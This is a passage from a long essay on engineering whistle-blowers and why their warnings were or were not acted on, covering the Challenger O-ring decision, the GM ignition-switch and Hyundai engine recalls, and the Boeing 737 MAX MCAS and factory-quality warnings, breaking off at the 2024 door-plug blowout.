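Lund explained his change of mind in his testimony. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the reversal only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. The shuttle had six field joints and five of them held, so anyone who had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

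The objections then went no further up the chain. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to warn him that rough seas might prevent the recovery of the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter settled at his own level. When William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, later asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, all four said they had not.

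### How the story came out

At the Commission's first public hearing, on 6 February, a Marshall manager briefly described the teleconference. After he mentioned some concern about the cold and said that Thiokol had recommended launching, the Commission moved on.

That weekend the New York Times reported on internal NASA warnings about the seals. It had obtained six documents, including a memo of 23 July 1985 by Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst who had joined the agency that month. The story led Rogers to call a closed session for Monday 10 February and ask NASA for all its records on the seals. According to the Commission's transcript, Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, advised the members to discount Cook's memo "to a fairly great extent" because Cook was a newcomer who had been "picking up things in a hallway". Cook lacked engineering expertise, but he was right that the engineers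 around him were worried. He testified in public the next day.

Later in the closed session, the astronaut Sally Ride asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about O-rings in the cold. Marshall's director reminded Mulloy of the discussion with Thiokol. Mulloy said that Thiokol had pointed out that the launch would be colder than any before, and that "we all concluded that there was no problem". He left out the recommendation not to launch.

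NASA had brought McDonald along to help with its presentation. He remembered being unable to contain himself and speaking up from the back, but in the transcript Mulloy tells Rogers, the chairman, that McDonald wants to make a point. McDonald then supplied what Mulloy had omitted, that Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F and had sent NASA the charts. He also acknowledged that the company had changed its mind and that much of its data really was inconclusive. Rogers decided to question the people who had made the decision.

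Four days later the Commission took sworn evidence from nine Thiokol witnesses in another closed session. Boisjoly writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that company lawyers had advised the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and Thompson ignored the advice. About five days later, at another interview, Boisjoly gave a Commission member a packet of his memos and activity reports.

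Little of this had reached the public by 20 February, when NPR broadcast an account of the teleconference from two anonymous Thiokol engineers. Decades later, with their permission, NPR named them as Boisjoly and Ebeling. Thiokol had ordered its staff not to talk, and both men feared for their jobs. Two reporters had interviewed them separately, about 1,700 miles apart, and the engineers' accounts matched. On 25 February Boisjoly read the July memo aloud at a public hearing, where Lund also explained why he had switched from thinking as an engineer to thinking as a manager.

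### Punishment and protection

Thiokol demoted McDonald after he spoke up. It gave Boisjoly the title of seal redesign coordinator, but he later learned that a senior executive had secretly ordered him kept away from NASA. On 1 May the same executive rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry. The next day Rogers asked both men about their current jobs and was visibly upset by their answers. The Commission released the testimony, and Thiokol was heavily criticized. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of its engineers.

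The threat worked for McDonald. KPBS reported that Thiokol promoted him to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, writing within about a year of these events, insisted that McDonald had only got his old job back and was not leading the redesign. The promotion may have come after Boisjoly wrote this. Either way, McDonald stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

Boisjoly thought his own restoration was superficial. Some colleagues believed the testimony had damaged the company, and its chief executive spoke as though Boisjoly and McDonald were on probation. In July 1986 Boisjoly stopped going to work, spent six months on sick leave, and then went on disability pay at 60% of his salary. Congress could get a job title changed by threatening an $800 million contract, but it could do little about how colleagues and managers treated him each day.

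### Pressure, habit or bad charts?

The Commission blamed pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall" to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's contract was up for renewal that year and, according to Michigan Public, imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much, and Hardy thought the discussion was no fiercer than many others. Hardy had also said that he would not overrule Thiokol, so the company could have stopped the launch by sticking to its advice. Pressure is a good explanation for why it didn't, but it does little to explain why the joint was still in use after four years of damage.

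In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained those years as the normalization of deviance, in which people see a departure from the intended design, nothing terrible follows, and they come to treat the departure as normal. The Commission's history of the joint fits this well. At first, any damage to an O-ring was a surprise. Then Thiokol calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. When the nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. The engineers took part in this too. Boisjoly's July memo criticised the "mistakenly accepted position" that it was fine to fly while they studied the problem, and McDonald signed the request to close the problem.

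Vaughan's idea fits the final evening less well. Mulloy had justified his waivers by arguing that each flight stayed within NASA's experience. A launch at 29°F would be 24 degrees colder than any earlier flight, so by his own rule he should have asked for a delay himself.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on data display, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. The engineers never plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Boisjoly's reproduction of the charts supports this criticism. The table of O-ring temperatures included only two past flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and gas had blown past the seals on both. Anyone could conclude from those two flights that temperature made no difference, and Marshall's managers said so. On another chart, the engineers acknowledged that four test motors had fired at 47 to 52°F with no leak, although technicians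 had first repaired the putty in those motors by hand.

In the full record, however, all four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in a field joint, compared with three of the nineteen inspected flights at 66°F or above. (The boosters from a twentieth warm flight sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

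In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), a reply to Tufte, the philosopher Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two others argued that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte wanted them to plot, and that his graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also thought he was measuring the wrong effect. The engineers' main fear that night was that cold rubber would respond too slowly to seal at all, whereas Tufte's graph showed how much damage earlier flights had suffered. The original charts support them on the last point, since the one Boisjoly called the heart of the discussion was about timing.

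Still, a count of all the flights would have answered Marshall's best objection, the leak at 75°F. Whether it would have stopped the launch depends on what the engineers had to prove. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from before the accident to estimate the risk of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, about the temperature of the joint at launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. These figures are uncertain, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near 31°F. If Lund had presented them that night, a 13% chance of killing seven people would have stopped the launch if Marshall had to be convinced that the boosters were safe, but not if Thiokol had to prove that they would fail, because they would probably hold.

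The reversed burden of proof therefore explains more of the final decision than the quality of the charts does. It also fits the other two explanations. Years of tolerated damage had made flying the default, so an objection needed special proof, and customer pressure made Thiokol's managers willing to accept the demand for that proof.

### The same evidence before and after

Before the launch, people with the power to act heard the engineers at least twice. Lund set up a team because of the July memo, and on 27 January he followed their advice for a couple of hours. The blackened grease and the tests on cold rubber also corroborated their evidence fairly well. But Thiokol neither fixed the joint nor held to its advice, so the warnings did not meet the criteria of correction and timeliness.

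After the accident, the engineers had little new technical evidence, but they had a different audience. The Commission had no launch to protect and could demand documents, and with seven people dead, NASA, rather than the engineers, now had to explain itself. The Commission heard McDonald's statement on the spot, and the faxed charts, Boisjoly's memos and the testimony of Thiokol's own executives corroborated it. NASA grounded the fleet before the old joint could kill anyone else, and resumed flights in 1988 with a redesigned joint that worked.

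The engineers deserve only part of the credit for the new joint. Photographs had shown a flame on the side of the booster, and the Commission was already asking about O-rings when McDonald spoke, so NASA would probably have found the faulty seal without him. Outsiders would have had much more trouble learning that Thiokol had first advised against the launch and that Marshall had not passed this on. NASA responded by changing its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. That change was less durable than the new joint. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found that organisational barriers had kept safety concerns from getting through.

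## Why was a General Motors insider ignored while a Hyundai engineer won recalls?

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers had known for more than a decade that the switch turned too easily. After the recall, reporters found Courtland Kelley, a GM inspector who had lost his career for warning his bosses about leaking fuel lines. GM did recall vehicles because of those warnings, which were unrelated to the ignition switch. Nobody at GM is known to have reported the switch problem to a regulator. Hyundai engineer Kim Gwang-ho reported an engine defect to regulators in two countries, and recalls followed in both.

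### A switch that turned too easily

An ignition switch has a Run position for driving and an Accessory position that powers the radio but not the engine. Inside GM's switch, a spring pressed a small plunger into a notch to hold the key in Run. The plunger was too short to hold it firmly, so a heavy key ring, a bump in the road or the driver's knee could turn the key to Accessory. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. GM had designed the frontal airbags not to inflate in a parked car, so they also switched off, and a driver who lost control could crash without them.

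Slides by McSwain Engineering (2014), a firm that examined the switches for a victim's family, show that turning a 2005 switch out of Run took 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque, compared with 17.57 for a newer replacement. GM's specification called for at least 15. A weight of about 300 grams hanging three centimetres to one side of the lock would have turned the old switch, while the new one would have needed about 600 grams.

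GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below the specification. The engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, knew the switch was troublesome. He called it the "switch from hell" in an email quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). It is still unclear why he approved it. Fortune (2014) noted that he had no obvious motive such as money.

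### Courtland Kelley's warnings

Kelley joined GM in 1983 and later inspected new vehicles in rail yards on their way to dealers. Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed his story, largely from court papers, in an article reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). GM had set up the inspections to catch rattles, but Kelley testified in 2000 that they were turning up two or three significant safety defects a month. When he told his supervisor that he might have to go to the federal government, the supervisor "cringed" and asked him not to. Kelley gave him 60 days to act but ultimately did not go to the government.

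In November 2001, Kelley found a Chevrolet TrailBlazer leaking fuel at a yard in Tampa. Similar reports arrived from around the country, and by December he had photographs of nine leaking vehicles and had identified wrong-sized fasteners on the fuel line as the likely cause. Kelley testified that a GM investigator told him a recall would be far too expensive. The investigator denies resisting a recall and says GM never let cost influence safety recalls. According to Kelley's lawsuit, his campaign gained momentum when an executive's company car ruptured a fuel line on the motorway. GM recalled 60,044 vehicles in April 2002.

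Dealers then told Kelley that vehicles outside the recall were leaking too. In June he wrote to his boss's boss that GM was breaking the law. He agreed to soften the wording, but set another 60-day deadline, after which he would go to the authorities. Sixty-three days later GM added 76,000 vehicles to the recall. Kelley said a manager described further recalls as a "direct response" to his concerns.

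GM had already moved Kelley off the inspections, and that autumn it gave him a "special assignment" that he said carried no responsibilities. He sued in January 2003 under a Michigan whistle-blower law. GM replied that the law did not cover him because he still had a job with the same pay and benefits. His lawyer, who fell ill around this time, missed a hearing in April 2004, and the judge closed the case without deciding whether Kelley's warnings were right. Kelley stayed at GM, moving from post to post with no prospect of promotion, according to a former colleague who had also sued the company over safety.

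### How stalling became an inconvenience

GM began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, the best-known car with the weak switch, as Kelley's lawsuit was failing. Customers, journalists and GM's own staff soon reported that the engine could cut out while they were driving. Valukas told the senators that one engineer classed the first internal report of a Cobalt stall as a customer convenience issue, and that committees then accepted his judgement. Those who investigated the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags were disabled when the engine cut out.

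Others shared their view of stalling. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive in 2014, told the hearing that the whole industry had held it. Senator Edward Markey said that Transportation Department officials had agreed with GM in 2004 that a stall was not necessarily a safety problem. But the Center for Auto Safety (2014), in a letter about Valukas's report, accused him of omitting documents showing that GM's senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect.

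Classifying the problem as a matter of convenience changed how GM treated the cost of a repair. A carmaker has to remedy a safety defect, but it can weigh fixing an inconvenience against other uses of its budget. GM's engineers debated which fixes were cost-effective. In March 2005 they presented one committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself, according to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. An exhibit list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) records that GM closed a problem report because no fix offered an "acceptable business case".

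One fix GM rejected would have replaced the slot in the key's head with a small round hole. The slot let the key ring slide to one side and gain leverage over the switch, while a hole would have kept the weight nearer the centre. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, a 2015 statement, federal prosecutors described the change as a simple improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. For all 2.6 million cars later recalled, the total would have been less than $2.6 million, under a fifth of the official $14.2 million value of preventing one death. GM switched to a hole in 2009.

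Meanwhile, GM warned dealers but not owners. In a February 2005 notice, it told dealers that the engine could stall and that they should advise customers to take nonessential items off their key rings.

Kelley's old job had passed to Steven Oakley, who used to work for him. In March 2005 Oakley reviewed an engineer's memo about the Cobalt's ignition. He later told Valukas's team that he felt pressure to call problems matters of convenience, and was afraid to insist on safety after seeing his predecessor "pushed out of the job for doing just that". He put the word "stall" in a draft bulletin for dealers, expecting it to attract attention, but GM's product investigators took it out. Dealers had already seen the word in the February notice, but Businessweek thought that federal regulators would probably have noticed it in a bulletin. GM's treatment of Kelley over fuel leaks therefore helped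 to silence someone who knew about the ignition switch.

### The changed part

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger and a new spring, which made the switch harder to turn, but he did not change the part number. A chronology in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) dates the approval to 26 April and notes "No P/N change".

This misled GM for years. Its investigators could see that airbag failures were much more common in Cobalts built before the 2008 model year, but the parts records listed the same switch for every car, and DeGiorgio told them he had never changed it. Other engineers could also have told them about the change. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that some had received emails about the new part, and that one safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. Nobody took apart an old switch and a new one to compare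 them.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old from Georgia, died in March 2010 after the ignition switch in her 2005 Cobalt failed and she lost control of the car. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineering expert, Mark Hood. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), Hood collected switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, measured the torque of each, studied X-rays, and finally dismantled them. He found that the plungers in the weak switches were visibly different from those in the newer ones.

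Cooper could then question GM's engineers under oath about the change. Valukas said that GM's staff understood what had happened only when Hood made this comparison in 2013, and that the company took ten more months to recall the car. Delphi, which made the switch, confirmed the change in October. According to NHTSA, GM executives met on 17 December but did not agree to report the defect. Businessweek's list of the dead included a 23-year-old man from Quebec who lost control of his Cobalt in June 2013, between Hood's discovery and the recall.

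The Meltons settled with GM for $5 million. Claims Journal's *GM Settles Faulty Ignition Switch Death Suit That Spurred Millions of Recalls* (2015) reports that they later asked GM to cancel the agreement and sued again, alleging that the company had hidden evidence from them. The second settlement was confidential. At the Senate hearing, GM's chief lawyer refused to recommend unsealing earlier settlements over the switch, although he said that government agencies could see them. Settlements can keep evidence that a lawsuit forced a company to reveal from reaching other families.

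### What the recall and penalties covered

GM told NHTSA about the defect on 7 February 2014. NHTSA (2014) counted 619,122 cars in the first recall, and later additions brought the total to about 2.6 million.

GM first linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch, and by September 2015 it acknowledged 15. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that the compensation fund GM paid for had by then accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, told senators that it assessed whether the switch was a legal cause of the crash and disregarded speeding, drinking or texting by the driver. The switch was therefore not necessarily the only cause of each of the 124 deaths.

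GM paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million, the maximum, under a 2014 consent order. In 2015 it forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid trial on charges of wire fraud and of hiding the defect from NHTSA if it met certain terms for three years. It also parted with 15 employees.

Prosecutors and Valukas gave different accounts of GM's motives. Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect, and in a press release kept by the Center for Auto Safety, GM stressed that he had found no cover-up and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. But GM admitted to prosecutors that it knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months, although the law required it to do so within five working days.

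Both accounts can be right, because they mostly concern different years. In 2005 the committees knew that cars were losing power at speed and refused a cheap repair, but they do not seem to have understood that they were risking lives. After the spring of 2012 some of GM's investigators, supervisors and lawyers did understand this, yet they kept the inquiry outside the normal recall process while dealers went on selling used cars with the faulty switch.

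### Kim Gwang-ho and the Hyundai engines

Kim had worked at Hyundai in South Korea for more than twenty years, most recently on quality. He reported a problem in the Theta II, an engine used in popular cars from Hyundai and its sister company, Kia. Its bearings could wear out, causing the engine to seize at speed and sometimes catch fire. Hyundai had already recalled about 470,000 Sonatas in the United States in September 2015, blaming metal debris left over from manufacturing, but Kim believed the problem was more extensive.

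The Hyundai engineer says he first went to the company's internal auditors. When that produced no result, he flew to Washington in 2016 and told NHTSA that Hyundai was not doing enough about the engine. Posky (2021), in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*, notes that he brought an internal report from Hyundai's quality team. In South Korea, he gave the transport ministry a list of 32 suspected defects and also spoke to reporters.

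Hyundai dismissed him that November for leaking trade secrets and filed a criminal complaint against him. South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission ordered the company to take him back. He returned in the spring of 2017 but left within weeks, and Hyundai dropped its complaint.

By then the recalls had begun. In March 2017 Hyundai and Kia recalled about 1.2 million more vehicles in the United States. In April they recalled about 170,000 vehicles with the same type of engine in South Korea. In May the Korean ministry ordered them to recall roughly 240,000 vehicles for five other defects that Kim had reported.

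NHTSA then investigated whether the American recalls had come too late. In November 2020 it announced agreements with both companies, setting out its view that they had delayed recalling over 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information. NHTSA put the combined penalties at $210 million, including money for safety improvements and sums due only if the companies broke the agreements. The government collected $81 million in cash.

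Kim received 30% of that cash, the largest share allowed under a programme that Congress created in 2015. NHTSA's list of decisions gives the amount as $24.3 million, or 30% of $81 million. The agency announced the award, its first, in November 2021, about five years after Kim came forward. His law firm, Constantine Cannon, credits his information for NHTSA's findings. The firm has an interest in saying so, but NHTSA could not have paid him the maximum unless it valued his evidence highly.

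### Why the outcomes differed

Kelley and Kim fared differently later, but both argued, with evidence from inside their companies, that a recall was too small, and both saw the recall grow. In the switch case, no insider made the same argument to someone able to act on it.

Kelley's evidence included photographs, a likely mechanical cause and reports from dealers, and Kim's included his employer's own analysis. The people who worried about the Cobalt in 2005 knew that the car stalled but not that the airbags stopped working, and without that link it was hard to argue that the switch would kill people. After 2006, the unchanged part number hid the best clue.

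Kelley only threatened to go outside GM, while Kim reported Hyundai to NHTSA. GM extended the recall three days after Kelley's deadline. His threat probably helped, although GM said in court that the manager had acted on the memo at once, and it may have been planning the extension anyway. But because Kelley never went to NHTSA, the agency had no reason to ask how GM had handled his complaint, and GM could deal with him as it liked. Kim's report led NHTSA to examine Hyundai's conduct as well as its engines.

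Going to the regulator would not have been enough by itself. Markey told the 2014 hearing that NHTSA had received a Wisconsin State Patrol Academy report in 2007 that correctly blamed the ignition switch for the airbags' failure in a crash that killed two teenagers. Two of the agency's contractors had described similar crashes in 2006 and 2007. A House committee later listed NHTSA's missed opportunities in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*. GM made the agency's task harder by declining to explain some fatal crashes, and NHTSA accepted "GM opts not to respond" as an answer.

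Timing also helped Kim. He went to NHTSA two years after the switch scandal, when Congress had criticised the agency for missing a defect and had raised the maximum penalty, so the agency had strong reasons not to miss another. Hyundai had already begun to recall the engine he reported, so he only had to persuade officials that the company had understated a known problem. If Oakley had called the agency in 2005, he would have reached officials who doubted that stalling was a safety problem.

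Two cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. Kelley and Kim worked in different countries, under different laws and fourteen years apart, and both became known because something dramatic happened to them or their companies. NHTSA already knew about the Theta II from the 2015 recall, and complaints from owners might have forced Hyundai to extend that recall even if Kim had not come forward in 2016.

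| Disclosure | Heard? | Corroborated? | Corrected? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley on fuel leaks, 2001–02 | Yes, after pressure | Yes, by dealers' reports | Yes, in two recalls | Apparently |
| Oakley's wording on the switch, 2005 | No | Not then | No | No |
| Hood on the switch, 2013 | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by Delphi | Yes | No |
| Kim on the Theta II, 2016 | Yes | Yes, by NHTSA's investigation | Largely | Partly |

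Hood was an outsider whose finding had the effect an insider's disclosure might have had years earlier. Kelley's case is marked "apparently" because Businessweek mentioned no injuries from the leaking vehicles. The engines Kim reported kept failing while he waited for the recall, and in 2019 Hyundai and Kia recalled some of the repaired cars again because mechanics might have fitted a fuel pipe badly when they replaced the engine.

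## What did Boeing employees report, and what changed as a result?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both times, the aircraft's software pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of another MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts. The crashes began with a design flaw and the blowout with a production error, and mostly different employees knew about the two problems. A few people at Boeing questioned the software before the crashes, but colleagues reassured them, and the clearest of these warnings never reached the FAA. Complaints about the factories did reach regulators, who paid much more attention to them after the blowout.

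### How MCAS brought down two aircraft

The MAX updated an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could tilt a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

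MCAS reacted to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a false reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on the Indonesian Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots kept pulling the nose up until they lost control.

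Pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the tail surface. A crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, after a third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening. But that crew did not record that it had used the switches, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual.

Late in the design, in March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a change that made MCAS more powerful by letting it act at lower speeds and move the tail further. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, later told the committee that when he approved the change he did not know MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and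 the request.

Boeing already had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It found no record of sending them to the FAA and said no rule required it to.

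### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off their schedules, making the MAX harder to sell against a new model from Airbus. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing $391 million.

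Teal described avoiding simulator training as a "design objective", and this objective affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that helps expose a faulty sensor. Boeing already used it on the 787. Managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

The same aim affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a June 2013 meeting, employees planned to present it as an addition to an older system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The FAA provisionally accepted the computer course in August 2016 and estimated that it would take pilots about two hours.

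Boeing left MCAS, a system that could take control of the tail, out of the manual. This was a concealed tradeoff, because pilots and passengers bore a risk that Boeing had accepted partly to save money on training. There is a good reason to keep two versions of an aircraft alike, since pilots who switch between them are less likely to get confused, but it does not justify hiding such a system.

### Employees who worked for the regulator

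Under delegated certification, some Boeing employees check the company's designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but they are supposed to apply the agency's rules as an FAA engineer would. Boeing has held its current type of authorisation since 2009, and more than 1,000 of its staff do this work. The FAA would struggle to replace them, and they know the products better than an outsider could.

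The representatives also face pressure from the people who decide their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers had these figures while the company was certifying the MAX, but the public learned of them only after a whistle-blower gave the survey to the committee.

Investigators found four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to pass on important information to the FAA. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test. Another knew that the light meant to warn of disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and accepted Boeing's plan to wait until 2020 to fix it. Some of these omissions broke no rule. The representatives may have thought their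 job was to answer the FAA's questions rather than volunteer everything the agency might want to know.

Telling the FAA might not have been enough either. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues kept quiet. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

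### Warnings before the crashes

The warnings closest to the cause of the crashes came in brief internal exchanges. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing's test pilots played down these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the tail badly out of position.

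None of these people seems to have had all the relevant information. The 2016 exchange came closest, because it covered both the bad sensor data and the repeated activation. If the representative had sent that exchange to the FAA with the ten-second test result, the agency would have had good reason to reopen the safety analysis more than two years before the first crash.

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer and senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, gave a much stronger warning about a different problem. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that production pressure was harming quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop production in such conditions, the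 executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and the Lion Air aircraft crashed three months after the meeting.

Pierson had warned about tired workers and unfinished jobs, but he did not predict the crash, since he knew nothing of the flaw in MCAS. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been rebuilt by a Florida repair firm and installed by a mechanic in Indonesia the day before the crash, so it did not come from Renton. The Ethiopian case is less clear. Ethiopian investigators blamed the false readings on electrical faults dating from production, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. Even if the Ethiopian investigators are right, a sensor fault alone should not have been able to bring the aircraft down.

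### What came out afterwards

A week after the second crash, Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times published an investigation based on interviews with current and former engineers at Boeing and the FAA. He reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA listed 0.6 degrees as the most MCAS could move the tail at one time, when the finished version could move it 2.5 degrees. The analysis had also missed the danger that MCAS could reset itself and move the tail again. The engineers who spoke to Gates gave the public its first detailed account of how Boeing and the FAA had misjudged MCAS.

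Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint later that spring. He alleged that managers had rejected safety improvements, including synthetic airspeed, because of cost and the effect on pilot training. The Seattle Times reported the complaint in October 2019. Company emails from 2013 support his account of why Boeing rejected the system. Ewbank thought synthetic airspeed might have caught the bad sensor data, but acknowledged that nobody could be certain it would have prevented the crashes.

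The most notorious evidence came from private messages that employees never meant to disclose. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyer later said the simulator was at fault. Forkner had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and he talked at least one airline out of simulator training. In December 2017 he boasted that he saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too.

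The House committee combined this evidence in a September 2020 report, which drew on whistle-blowers, two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Some of its language is harsh, but its main findings about MCAS rest on Boeing's own emails, minutes and test results, which do not depend on the politics of the people who collected them.

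None of these revelations led regulators to ground the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, once China, the European Union and others had already done so. When the MAX returned in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could act only once each time the angle became too steep. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

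### John Barnett and Joshua Dean

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing assembles the 787. He alleged that workers under pressure had taken defective parts from scrap bins and fitted them to aircraft, that sharp metal slivers lay near flight-control wiring, and that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he tested had failed. He raised these concerns with his managers, then with the FAA, and, after retiring in 2017, with the press.

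The FAA confirmed part of Barnett's account. A 2017 review found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and the agency ordered Boeing to fix the problem. FAA inspectors also found metal slivers on aircraft that Boeing had certified as free of them. Boeing denied installing scrapped parts. It acknowledged finding some faulty oxygen bottles from a supplier but said it had kept them off its aircraft. Nobody has linked an accident to the defects Barnett described.

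In January 2017 he filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA under the aviation whistle-blower law, alleging that managers had given him poor ratings, isolated him and pushed him into early retirement. OSHA found in Boeing's favour, and he appealed to an administrative judge. The case was still open in March 2024, when he travelled to Charleston to give evidence. Lawyers questioned him for two days, but he did not appear for the third. He had died of a gunshot wound, and the police concluded that it was suicide. His family sued Boeing in 2025, alleging that its treatment of him had led to his death, and the company later settled.

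Joshua Dean audited quality at Spirit AeroSystems, the Kansas company that built 737 fuselages for Boeing. He said that in October 2022 he told his managers about wrongly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome that keeps air in the cabin at the rear. Spirit fired him in April 2023, and he believed it was scapegoating him for a different defect that he had missed. He then complained to the FAA and gave a statement to shareholders who were suing Spirit. The company disputed the shareholders' account. But in August 2023, Boeing and Spirit acknowledged the badly drilled holes, which Boeing said posed no immediate danger, and began inspecting and repairing aircraft. Dean died of a sudden infection in the spring of 2024, less than two months after Barnett. The timing caused much speculation, but nobody has produced evidence of foul play in either death.

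### The door plug blowout

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the two seats beside the hole were empty.

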